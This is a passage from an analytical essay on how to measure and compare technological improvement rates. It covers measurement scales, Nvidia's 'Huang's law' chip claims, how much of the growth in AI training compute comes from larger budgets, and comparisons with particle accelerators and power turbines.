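A true zero does not solve this problem, since speed and kinetic energy both have one. *Measurement of the evolution of technology* (Coccia, 2018) reproduces S. S. Stevens's classification of scales, which includes a little-known type called the logarithmic interval scale. Raising every value on this scale to the same positive power p preserves the information in the measurements. If performance is measured on such a scale, the rate k has no definite value, because raising performance to the power p multiplies k by p. The ratio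 between two rates on the same measure is still definite, because p cancels.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon has nearly doubled, from 1.19 to 2.3. It would also have nearly doubled if METR had reported the square root of the horizon, so the finding that AI sped up does not depend on the choice of exponent. The finding that AI improved twice as fast as gene sequencing does depend on it, because the square root's original growth rate would have been only 0.60, almost the same as sequencing's long-run average of 0.58.

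One way to settle the exponent is to ask whether amounts add up. Coccia cites the physicist Norman Campbell, who argued that direct measurement is possible only for quantities that add the way physical objects do, such as length and weight. Two identical lamps give twice as many lumen-hours as one, but squaring the lumen-hours would imply that they give four times as much light. Dollars also add up, so there is no exponent to choose for light per dollar. Similarly, McNerney and colleagues' model of how designs improve requires a measure that adds up across a technology's components, such as cost.

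Speed fails this test because two aircraft flying at 900 km/h do not amount to one flying at 1,800 km/h. The time horizon also fails, because two models that can each do a one-hour task do not amount to one that can do a two-hour task.

### Measures based on function

Another way to choose a measure is to ask what people use the technology for. Nobody buys a chip for its narrow lines. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, classify technologies by what they do and what they do it to. Their examples include:

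| | Matter | Energy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transform | Blast furnace | Engines, electric motors | Calculator |
| Transport | Truck | Electrical grid | Cables, radio, telephone, internet |
| Store | Warehouse | Batteries, flywheels | Magnetic tape and disks, books |

For most functions they measured output per unit of something that limits designers, such as cost or weight. Because each measure describes a function and not a particular device, the record can continue when one device replaces another. For example, the energy batteries store per kilogram kept rising without a visible break as lithium batteries overtook lead-acid ones. Over periods mostly longer than a century, energy technologies improved by 3 to 13% a year and information technologies by 19 to 37%.

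| Function | Measure | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storing energy | Watt-hours per kilogram | 2.8% |
| Storing energy | Watt-hours per dollar | 3.1% |
| Transporting energy | Watts × kilometres | 13.2% |
| Transporting energy | Watts × kilometres per dollar | 4.3% |
| Transforming information | Calculations per second | 36.8% |
| Transforming information | Calculations per second per dollar | 30.9% |

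Choosing a function narrows the range of measures, but the rate can still depend on which one is used. For power lines, dividing by construction cost removes two thirds of the apparent progress, because lines that carried more power over longer distances also cost more to build. Koh and Magee warn that their cost data for power lines are unreliable, though they believe the slower growth is real. The choice of measure made much less difference for calculating machines. Singh and colleagues assume that different measures of the same technology give roughly the same k. These results support that assumption better for information than for energy.

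The choice of measure can also change which device is ahead. By 2005 lithium batteries stored the most energy per kilogram, but no other battery had beaten lead-acid on energy per dollar.

### Dividing by cost, mass or volume

The power lines show why analysts prefer intensive measures, but dividing by cost doesn't remove every effect of size. A blast furnace's capacity depends on its volume, while its cost depends mainly on its surface area, so a larger furnace produces more per dollar. Basnet and Magee cite a finding that doubling capacity raises cost by only 60%, which means 25% more capacity per dollar. A larger furnace of the same design could therefore improve an intensive measure and save the buyer money without any new idea.

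*Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010) tries to separate size from innovation by comparing proportions. It calculates the thirty possible ratios between each aircraft's engine power, wingspan, length, take-off weight, speed and range. The Douglas DC-3, for example, had 1,636 kW of engine power and a take-off weight of 12,701 kg, or 0.13 kW per kilogram. A later aircraft with the same ratios counts as an enlarged copy under this method.

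Comparing aircraft by the ratios between six of their characteristics is a strict test of originality but a poor measure of performance. An aircraft with double the DC-3's value on all six would have the same ratios, so it would count as no advance even though it flew twice as fast and twice as far.

### Measures that combine several qualities

Designers often have to give up some of one quality to get more of another. Coccia describes a method associated with RAND, an American research organisation, that treats each design as a point in a space with one axis for each quality. The analyst fits a surface to the designs at a given state of the art:

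(x₁/a₁)ⁿ + (x₂/a₂)ⁿ + … = 1

Here each x is how much of one quality a design has, and each a is the most of that quality designers could achieve by giving up all the others. The exponent n sets the shape of the surface. A designer who trades range for speed moves along the surface, while a technical advance pushes the surface outwards. The forecaster Joseph Martino applied this approach to clipper ships, propeller aircraft and power transistors.

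A simpler method is to multiply the qualities together. *Technological change and productivity growth in the air transport industry* multiplies an airliner's speed by its passenger capacity to get its productivity in passenger-kilometres per hour. This measure suits airliners because commercial aircraft of every size exist to move passengers or freight (ICCT 2021).

The next table compares the DC-3, a 21-seat aircraft that entered service in 1936, with the Airbus A350 of 2015. The A350 figures come from *The Geography of Transport Systems*.

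| Measure | DC-3 | A350 | Gain | Average k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 274 | 902 | 3.3 | 0.015 |
| Range (km) | 1,650 | 15,200 | 9.2 | 0.028 |
| Kinetic energy per kilogram (kJ) | 2.9 | 31 | 11 | 0.030 |
| Passenger-kilometres per hour | 5,754 | 252,560 | 44 | 0.048 |

How fast airliners appear to have improved depends on whether we measure speed or passenger-kilometres per hour, which kept rising after airliners stopped getting faster. According to The Geography of Transport Systems, a Boeing 747 flown ten hours a day covers 3.5 times as many passenger-kilometres in a year as a Boeing 707, an earlier jet of similar speed. Nearly all of that gain came from extra seats.

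A 747 also costs more to buy and fly, so the combined measure still has to be divided by cost or fuel. Transport & Environment (2005) quotes an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that jets burned 70% less fuel per seat in 2000 than early jets did around 1960. Seat-kilometres per litre therefore grew at a rate of 0.03 per year, doubling every 23 years. Fuel is one of an airline's largest costs, so carrying a passenger one kilometre could keep getting cheaper even though speeds did not increase.

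Transport & Environment questions whether that 70% came from technology alone or also from changes in how airlines operate. ICCT notes that airlines can change the seating after delivery. Adding a row of seats lowers the fuel burned per seat without any improvement to the aircraft.

### Quality-adjusted prices

With a combined measure, the analyst decides how much each quality counts. Hedonic price methods instead estimate this from prices, by comparing models sold in the same year to find how much more buyers pay for extra speed or memory. Suppose next year's computer costs 10% more but has improvements that buyers paid 30% more for this year. Its quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 15%, because 1.10 divided by 1.30 is about 0.85.

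The National Research Council's *Deconstructing the Computer* (2005) describes the use of this method for computers. According to figures in the volume, American private investment in computers and related equipment rose by only 15% between 1995 and 2002, from $64.6 billion to $74.4 billion. But the price index fell to a fifth of its earlier level, so the 2002 spending bought 5.8 times as much equipment as the 1995 spending, after adjusting for quality. The amount of equipment per dollar grew by about 23% a year, compounded continuously.

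Hedonic prices can also help determine the exponent. If a computer twice as fast as another sells for 1.41 times as much in the same year, the value buyers place on a computer rises with the square root of its speed. A doubling of speed every two years would then count as an improvement rate of 0.17 per year, half the rate for speed itself.

Hedonic methods depend on prices reflecting quality, which Coccia says is doubtful when competition is weak. That is a concern for AI, since only a few companies sell the most capable models. Hedonic methods also need much more data than a list of prices, which is one reason Farmer and Lafond used unadjusted costs for most of the technologies they studied.

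### Efficiencies and other quantities with a ceiling

Koh and Magee report that the efficiency of steam power rose from less than 1% in 1700 to about 40% in 2000. They estimate that the efficiency of engines in general grew by 1.3% a year. If steam power kept improving at that rate, its efficiency would pass 100% around 2070, which is impossible. An exponential curve can describe efficiency well for centuries, but only while efficiency is far below its limit.

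Near the ceiling, a gain in efficiency, like a gain in a benchmark score, can look small or large depending on the measure. A rise from 98% to 99% adds about 1% to a machine's useful output but halves its losses. The added output matters more to someone buying energy, and the reduced losses matter more to someone designing a cooling system.

Unlike efficiency, power per kilogram and light per dollar are not limited to 100%. They can keep growing after efficiency levels off, for example when manufacturers use less material or cheaper labour.

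### Records and periods

Singh and colleagues base long-term rates on record-breaking results, because an individual product or company may stop improving while the technology as a whole keeps improving. But a record can never get worse, while an average price can rise, as European solar panel prices did in 2026. Comparing the best AI models with the average product of another industry would therefore favour AI.

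The measured improvement rate also depends on the length of the period. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) reports that the price of computer storage fell tenfold every 4.6 years between 1955 and 2015, which gives k = 0.50. But prices hardly fell after 2011, so using only the last four years would give a rate near zero.

Farmer and Lafond found that the costs of faster-improving technologies vary more from year to year. In their 13 years of data on DNA sequencing, the natural log of cost fell by an average of 0.84 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.83. If yearly changes are independent, the standard error is about 0.59 for a two-year average and 0.26 for a ten-year average. AI improvement rates based on only two or three years of data could be just as uncertain, even if every measurement is accurate.

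### A checklist for comparing AI with other technologies

A comparison of improvement rates is sound if both measures pass these tests:

- The measure refers to a fixed function, such as providing light or matching a set level of performance.
- It has a ratio scale, no nearby ceiling, and a good reason for its exponent.
- It is intensive, so spending more does not count as progress.
- The data include only record-setting results.
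- The two rates cover periods of similar length.

The last column of the table gives the length of AI's record, which limits the periods available for comparison.

| AI quantity | Fixed function | Ratio scale | Intensive | Records only | Length of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No, it is an input | Yes | No | If limited to the largest runs | Over a decade |
| Price-performance of chips | Yes, computation | Yes | Yes | If limited to the best chips | Over a decade; much longer for computing in general |
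| Algorithmic efficiency | Yes, at a fixed score | Yes | Yes | If limited to the best methods | About a decade |
| Effective compute | No | Yes | No | If limited to the largest runs | About a decade |
| Time horizon | Partly, mostly software tasks | Yes for hours, disputed for ability | No | Yes, for the best models | Since 2019 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Partly, the benchmarks change | No | No | Yes, for the best models | A few years |
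| Benchmark score | Yes, a fixed test | No for ability, and capped at 100% | No | If limited to the best scores | Often short, because of the cap |
| Price of a fixed capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the cheapest model | A few years |

Price-performance and algorithmic efficiency meet these tests about as well as the price of a fixed capability does. But all three leave out abilities that no earlier model had at any price. Claims about how quickly the best models are gaining new abilities therefore have to rely on measures such as the time horizon, which are harder to compare with the records of other technologies.

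## Whether AI chips outpace Moore's law

Chips are the easiest part of AI to compare with earlier technologies because researchers have decades of price-performance records for computing. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for computer graphics and do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, has claimed since 2018 that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law.

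### Huang's law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a company conference in 2018 that Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, while Moore's law would have made them ten times faster. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes the speech. The 25-fold gain was for simulating molecules, not for AI. Huang's tenfold figure for Moore's law means doubling every 18 months, whereas doubling every two years gives less than a sixfold gain.

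The name "Huang's law" came from a journalist who covered the speech. Perry reports in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* that Huang wanted to count advances in algorithms, chip architecture, memory and connections between chips, as well as in circuits. In 2020 Christopher Mims popularised the name in the Wall Street Journal, defining the law as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years, which is only slightly faster than Moore's law. But the Nvidia figures he cited showed a 317-fold gain in seven and a half years, or more than a doubling every year.

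Nvidia later made larger claims. At a 2024 trade show, it claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years. Huang has also spoken of "Moore's law squared", which would double the improvement rate to 0.69, and of a millionfold gain in a decade.

| Claim | What it counts | Gain | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 speech | Molecular simulations on Nvidia GPUs | 25 in 5 years | 0.64 | 13 months |
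| 2020 article | Peak speed of one chip on AI calculations | 317 in 7.5 years | 0.77 | 11 months |
| 2024 trade show | Peak speed of one chip, using ever simpler numbers | 1,000 in 8 years | 0.86 | 10 months |
| "Moore's law squared" | AI in general | About 1,000 in 10 years | 0.69 | 12 months |
| Millionfold gain | Chips, systems, software and models together | 1 million in 10 years | 1.38 | 6 months |

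Only the single-chip claims can be compared with transistors per chip. The millionfold figure includes better algorithms and larger systems, so it is closer to effective compute.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compares the peak speeds of individual chips for inference, which means running a model after its training. The K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 of 2022 could do 4,000 trillion, a 1,015-fold increase. Dally attributes the increase to four factors, whose product is exactly 1,000.

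| Source of the gain | Factor | k over ten years | Share of the total rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 0.28 | 40% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 | 0.25 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 0.09 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 0.07 | 10% |
| All four | 1,000 | 0.69 | 100% |

The largest gain came from representing numbers with fewer bits, which makes them less precise. AI models work well with much less precision than most scientific software needs. The K20X used 32 bits per number, and the H100 could use eight. This fourfold cut in bits shrinks the circuits needed for multiplication by more than a factor of four. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying two 8-bit ones.

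Specialised instructions let a chip use a larger share of its energy for arithmetic. Fetching and decoding an instruction, along with the numbers it needs, takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A simple multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy goes on this overhead. Nvidia's newer chips have tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. Each of these instructions uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead.

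Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips can do this when at least two of every four numbers in a model are zero, which doubles their peak speed. Only developers who can trim their models to fit that pattern can use this speedup.

The move from a 28-nanometre to a 5-nanometre manufacturing process contributed a factor of only 2.5. The other three factors alone would have made the chip 400 times faster. However, 2.5 probably understates what Moore's law contributed. Doubling every two years would give a chip 32 times as many transistors after a decade, and engineers need transistors to build tensor cores. Some of the benefit of extra transistors is therefore counted in the other three factors.

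Several of these gains are hard to repeat. Overhead now accounts for 16% of the energy in the best case above, so eliminating it would save at most that much. Number formats also can't shrink much further. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the chart to Nvidia's B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion operations per second using 4-bit numbers. Those can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit.

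The B200 was five times as fast as the H100 on this chart. Dally's updated factors are 2 for the 4-bit format, 2 for die size (the B200 joins two large pieces of silicon), and 1.2 for the manufacturing process. Multiplied together, they make 4.8, nearly all of the gain. Dally also puts the twelve-year improvement at 1,250-fold for energy efficiency and 5,000-fold for speed, which implies that power use per chip rose about fourfold.

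Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's website, reports that Dally is confident new number formats, more sparsity and better memory circuits will sustain the law. In 2024 Dally estimated that such changes could make hardware another ten times more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, that would take a little over three years.

### Independent measurements

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of AI chip performance that covers arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, explains that the last two also affect how quickly a model can answer. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with sales figures and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the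 number of chips, so neither shows how much each chip improved. But the growth factor for agents was 77% larger, which suggests that the newest chips improved more at running agents than their operations per second imply.

The longest record for individual chips is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Based on exponential fits, peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for 32-bit arithmetic, both faster than Moore's law.

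Epoch AI covers chips from many makers and finds slower growth than Del Sozzo and colleagues do, with 16-bit speed doubling every 2.3 years. One reason for the difference is that Epoch AI tracks tensor cores separately from ordinary arithmetic circuits, while Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them because both share the chip's limited space. Combining them is a sensible way to measure what a buyer gets, but the resulting growth rate includes the one-time jump in speed when tensor cores arrived.

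| Measure | Source | Growth per year | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Moore's law | 41% | 0.35 | 2.0 years |
| 16-bit speed | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 62% | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
| 32-bit speed | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 51% | 0.41 | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit speed | Epoch AI | 36% | 0.31 | 2.3 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% | 0.34 | 2.0 years |
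| 16-bit speed per dollar | Epoch AI | 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| 16-bit speed per watt, best Nvidia chips | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 55% | 0.44 | 1.6 years |
| Memory bandwidth | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 23% | 0.20 | 3.4 years |

Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that energy efficiency across different makers' chips doubles every two years, the same rate as Moore's law.

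Even the MIT fixed-precision series include some changes of number format. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. Since 2020, their 32-bit series has included a tensor-core format that Epoch AI labels 19-bit. Excluding gains from tensor cores and simpler number formats, Epoch AI found that operations per second grew only about 20% a year, doubling every 3.8 years.

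Comparing only chips that have tensor cores avoids the one-time jump. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's V100 of 2017 could do about 120 trillion 16-bit tensor operations per second, and the B300 of 2025 could do 2,500 trillion. That is a 21-fold gain in a little over eight years, which gives k = 0.37 and a doubling every 1.9 years, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. But the B300 has two large pieces of silicon and the V100 has one, so speed per piece doubled only every 2.4 years.

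The price-performance of AI chips has at best kept pace with Moore's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite an estimate by Baily and colleagues, which excludes tensor cores, that the cost of GPU computing fell by about 24% a year (k = 0.27). All three estimates are about half the rate of 0.64 that Nordhaus found for computing per dollar from 1980 to 2006. The MIT prices are not adjusted for inflation, but adjusting them would raise the rate by only about 0.02 a year.

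Rapid growth in peak speed has precedents too. The peak 16-bit speed of each year's best Nvidia GPU grew by 69% a year, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as slightly slower than the growth of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. A reader of The Chip Letter says disk storage outpaced Moore's law for long periods because engineers could improve the disks, the heads and the data encoding at the same time.

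### Objections to Huang's law

Del Sozzo and colleagues object most strongly to mixing number formats. Nvidia's thousandfold gain in eight years comes from comparing 16-bit arithmetic on its P100 of 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200, and the B200 figure also relies on sparsity. At 16 bits and without sparsity, Epoch AI's data put the B200 at about 2,200 trillion operations per second, compared with 19 trillion for the P100. This reduces the gain to about 116-fold and the growth rate k from 0.86 to 0.59. Most of the remaining gain beyond Moore's law came from the introduction of tensor cores, which made the V100 about six times as fast as the P100, released a year earlier.

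Peak speed is also a poor guide to how fast a chip runs in practice. Nvidia calculates it at a clock speed that the chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. Memory also limits speed, because a chip has to wait when data arrives more slowly than it can process it. In the MIT data, 16-bit speed grew 32.5% a year faster than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found the same pattern in 2023, with bandwidth doubling only every 4.1 years.

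Newer chips also cost more and use more power. The launch price of the best Nvidia GPU rose 23% a year from 2007 to 2025, and its rated power went from 171 to 1,100 watts. Some of the gain in peak speed therefore comes from spending more, much as larger chips added to the transistor count under Moore's law.

The Chip Letter quotes the journalist Joel Hruska, who called Huang's law an illusion in 2020. He argued that it depended on Moore's law, that eight years of data was too little, and that the easy gains would run out. The Chip Letter replies that the gains have continued and that manufacturing explains only a small part of them. It accepts that the easy gains will run out, and proposes a weaker law in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but by less and less over time. Growth has not yet slowed on Dally's chart, but the B200 kept up the pace mainly by using a simpler number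 format and more silicon.

### Delivered performance

Defenders of Huang's law can reply that customers buy the ability to train or run a model, so if a 4-bit chip gives answers as good as a 16-bit chip's, its extra speed is a real improvement. The same reasoning favours measuring light rather than watts. On this view, software improvements count too. Dally's 2023 slides report that software updates alone made Nvidia's existing A100 chips up to 2.5 times faster at training in two and a half years.

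A measure of delivered performance still depends on what the seller chooses to compare. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its new Vera Rubin system produces over ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as its previous system, the GB300, when each user receives at least 50 tokens per second. The figures behind the claim are:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Requests served at once | 1,024 | 48 | 21 |
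| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 | 19 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 101 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 | 11 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |

The gain is 11-fold per kilowatt but 28-fold per chip, because each new chip uses two and a half times as much power. The gain also depends on the required speed. Serving many requests together usually makes better use of a chip but slows each answer, so a lower minimum speed would probably have let the GB300 serve many more users, which could have narrowed the gap. Nvidia reports gains of five to ten times across the three models it tested, so the headline figure comes from the most favourable one.

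Independent tests can reduce the seller's influence. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark that runs coding agents on different makers' chips, and warns that companies often tune their software for a particular test. Such benchmarks are too new to give a long-run rate of improvement. To match the records for lighting or computing, they would also have to report cost and hold the model, answer quality and required speed constant from year to year.

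## How much of AI's growth in computing is bought with larger budgets

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in AI computing. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 30 to 40% a year. Developers have made up the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer.

### Splitting the growth of training runs

The compute that goes into a training run is the product of three factors:

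training compute = number of chips × length of the run × operations per second per chip

Each factor's share of the growth is its k divided by the sum of the three factors' k values. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018 among the largest models of their time.

| Factor | Yearly factor | k | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 0.52 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 0.43 | 33% |
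| Performance per chip | 1.41 | 0.34 | 27% |
| All three | 3.65 | 1.29 | 100%, allowing for rounding |

The combined figure is lower than Epoch's direct estimate of 4.17-fold growth a year because developers disclose different details about different models. Among models for which all three factors are known, the product of those factors grew 4.27-fold a year. Developers have also learned to use more of their chips' theoretical speed, with the share rising about 10% a year, but Epoch had data for only 22 models and left this factor out.

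More chips and longer runs both mean paying for more hours of chip time, and together they account for nearly three quarters of the growth. Newer chips also cost more, so larger budgets paid for part of the gain in performance per chip. Epoch estimates that the performance a dollar buys grows 35% a year, or k = 0.30. If that contributed 0.30 of the total rate of 1.29, higher spending contributed the other 0.99, or 77%.

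Direct estimates of cost give spending a smaller share of the growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the total cost of training the largest models, including researchers' pay, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (k = 0.88). That is 61% of the growth rate in Epoch's direct estimate of training compute. The two methods use different sets of models, so a range of 60 to 80% for spending's share is about as precise as the evidence allows.

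The length of training runs, one of the three factors, may soon stop growing. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods, so a run beyond a certain length would be overtaken by a shorter one that began later. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months and expects training runs for the largest language models to reach it around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. To keep training compute growing at the same pace after that, developers would have to multiply their number of chips by about 2.6 each year instead of 1.7.

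### The largest machines

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, meaning systems on a single campus that can train large models. They measured growth from 2019 to early 2025 among systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating.

| Measure | Yearly factor | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5 | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 0.47 | 18 months |
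| Performance per chip | 1.6 | 0.47 | 18 months |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9 | 0.64 | 13 months |
| Power | 2.0 | 0.69 | 12 months |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 | 0.29 | 2.4 years |

Hardware cost grew 70% as fast as performance. The other 30% of performance growth came from performance per dollar, which rose about 32% a year, close to Epoch's figure for individual chips.

The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia chips. It cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and needed 13 megawatts of power. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion. Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance but cost 35 times as much. This comparison probably understates technical progress, because governments often get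 larger discounts than companies. Pilz and colleagues also think their cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three.

Governments paid for most traditional supercomputers and raised their budgets slowly. The performance of the world's fastest grew by a factor of only 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023 (k = 0.37), almost exactly the rate of Moore's law. AI supercomputers grew faster, partly because their chips suit AI calculations and partly because companies increased their spending much more quickly.

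### The world's supply of AI computing

The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (k = 1.19), according to Epoch AI. The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (k = 0.92). A total cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it, so unless additions speed up again, growth in total capacity should also slow towards 2.5 times a year. Additions may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

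The largest single sites have grown about as quickly as total capacity. In September 2024 the largest site, Colossus, had the computing power of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By late May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with the equivalent of 760,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest in November 2026, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, so about 70% of its growth came from using more electricity and 30% from getting more computing from each watt.

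OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. The company had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from about 100,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million over the same period. Electrical capacity grew about 9.5-fold and computing power 17-fold, so more efficient chips account for only a factor of about 1.8.

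### Particle accelerators

Physicists scaled up their machines at a comparable speed long before large AI models existed. M. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron in the early 1930s, plotted the energy of each new particle accelerator against the year it started up. *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*, by the blogger beamjockey, describes how the record machines fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. According to Symmetry, a particle physics magazine, Livingston published the chart in a 1954 book and noted that energy records rose tenfold every six years. That is a continuous growth rate of 0.38 per year, slightly faster than Moore's law.

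The physicist W. K. H. Panofsky, then director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, wrote in 1980 that collision energies had risen tenfold about every seven years since the early 1930s (k = 0.33). Fifty years at that rate amounts to a 14-million-fold increase. Panofsky also observed that every type of machine eventually reached a limit, and that a new idea then took over:

- Cyclotrons sent particles through the same accelerating voltage many times. They stalled at about 25 million electronvolts, because particles close to the speed of light fall out of step with the voltage.
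- Synchrotrons adjust the magnetic field and the timing as particles gain energy. They reached a few billion electronvolts by the early 1950s.
- Stronger focusing kept beams narrow, which allowed much smaller magnets. Synchrotrons with this improvement reached 400 billion electronvolts.
- Colliders, which physicists began to build in the 1960s, smash two beams together head-on. Much less energy goes to waste than when a beam hits a stationary target.

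How fast particle accelerators have improved depends on how their energy is measured. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* explains that Livingston charts usually show the energy a particle would need to produce the same collision with a stationary proton. At high energies, this figure quadruples whenever the collision energy doubles, so colliders seem to improve twice as fast as they would if the charts showed collision energy.

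Particle accelerators became much cheaper per unit of energy, but each record machine still cost more than the last. Estimates of the fall in cost per unit of energy range from ten-thousandfold to a millionfold over roughly half a century. At Panofsky's rate of growth, technology would account for about half of the increase in energy under the lower estimate and more than four fifths under the higher one. Either share is larger than the roughly 30% that technology contributed to the growth of AI supercomputers. The early costs are uncertain, though, because physicists built some of the first machines partly from donated equipment.

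The United States planned to continue the trend with the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre ring in Texas that would have produced collisions of 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV). Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. Congress cancelled it that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and builders had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

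The American Tevatron reached 1.8 TeV in the late 1980s. Europe's Large Hadron Collider, which saved money by reusing an existing tunnel, broke the record for collision energy in 2009. It was designed for 14 TeV and has run at 13.6 TeV since 2022. Collision energy therefore rose about 7.6-fold in 35 years, or about 6% a year. The collider's next upgrade will increase the number of collisions but not their energy. A proposed 91-kilometre successor would not collide protons at higher energies until about the 2070s.

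### Power turbines

Steam turbines in power stations grew more slowly than accelerators but for longer. Richard Hirsh's *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989) traces their growth and stagnation. A Chicago power station installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1903. A 208-megawatt unit in nearby Indiana became the largest in 1929 and remained so for 25 years, through the Depression and the Second World War. New York had a 1,000-megawatt unit by 1965, and American utilities were installing 1,300-megawatt units by 1973. Size had grown 260-fold in 70 years, or about 8% a year.

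Utilities kept ordering larger turbines because these made cheaper electricity. Doubling the size of a unit did not double its cost, and engineers raised the temperature and pressure of the steam, which let each tonne of coal produce more power. Cheaper electricity increased demand, which justified still larger units.

The gains in efficiency ended first. By 1960, the best plants converted about 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, compared with a few per cent in the earliest stations. Higher efficiency required steam so hot that it damaged ordinary steels. The Eddystone plant near Philadelphia, designed for steam at about 650°C, had to run at a lower temperature, and most later plants used milder steam conditions.

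Larger generating units soon caused problems. Manufacturers had once gained years of experience with each size before building a larger one, but after the war they increasingly relied on extrapolation, which Hirsh considers a major cause of later failures. The 1,000-megawatt unit in New York, known as Big Allis, broke down soon after it started and was out of service for months. Large units were less reliable than smaller ones, and each failure took more power off the grid at once. Utilities therefore needed more spare capacity, which cancelled much of the saving from building larger units.

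Growth in demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities had less reason to take the risk. Today's largest units, in nuclear power stations, produce about 1,750 megawatts, only a third more than the record American units of 1973.

### Comparing the three scale-ups

| | Turbine size | Accelerator energy | AI training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of rapid growth | 1903–1973 | Early 1930s to 1980s | Since 2010 |
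| Average k | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Doubling time | 9 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Total gain | 260 | About 14 million in 50 years | Over a billion in 15 years |
| What ended rapid growth | Breakdowns, an efficiency limit, weaker demand | The cost of the next machine | Nothing so far |

AI has already scaled up further than either of the others, and in much less time. Neither earlier expansion ended because the economy could not afford more. The rapid growth of particle accelerators ended when their funders no longer thought a larger one was worth the price. The Super Collider's full cost was less than 0.2% of one year's American output, and the government would have spread it over more than a decade.

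Turbines are the closer parallel to AI in one respect, because customers paid for their output. The expansion paid for itself as long as larger turbines made cheaper power, and it ended when they no longer did. AI's expansion could end the same way if larger models stopped earning enough to cover their extra cost.

### The argument that budgets must run out

Spending that grows faster than the economy must eventually slow down, because otherwise it would take up the whole economy. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used this reasoning to estimate how long AI's early growth in computing could last. The computing used in the largest experiments was then growing about tenfold a year, while the cost of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. As a result, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

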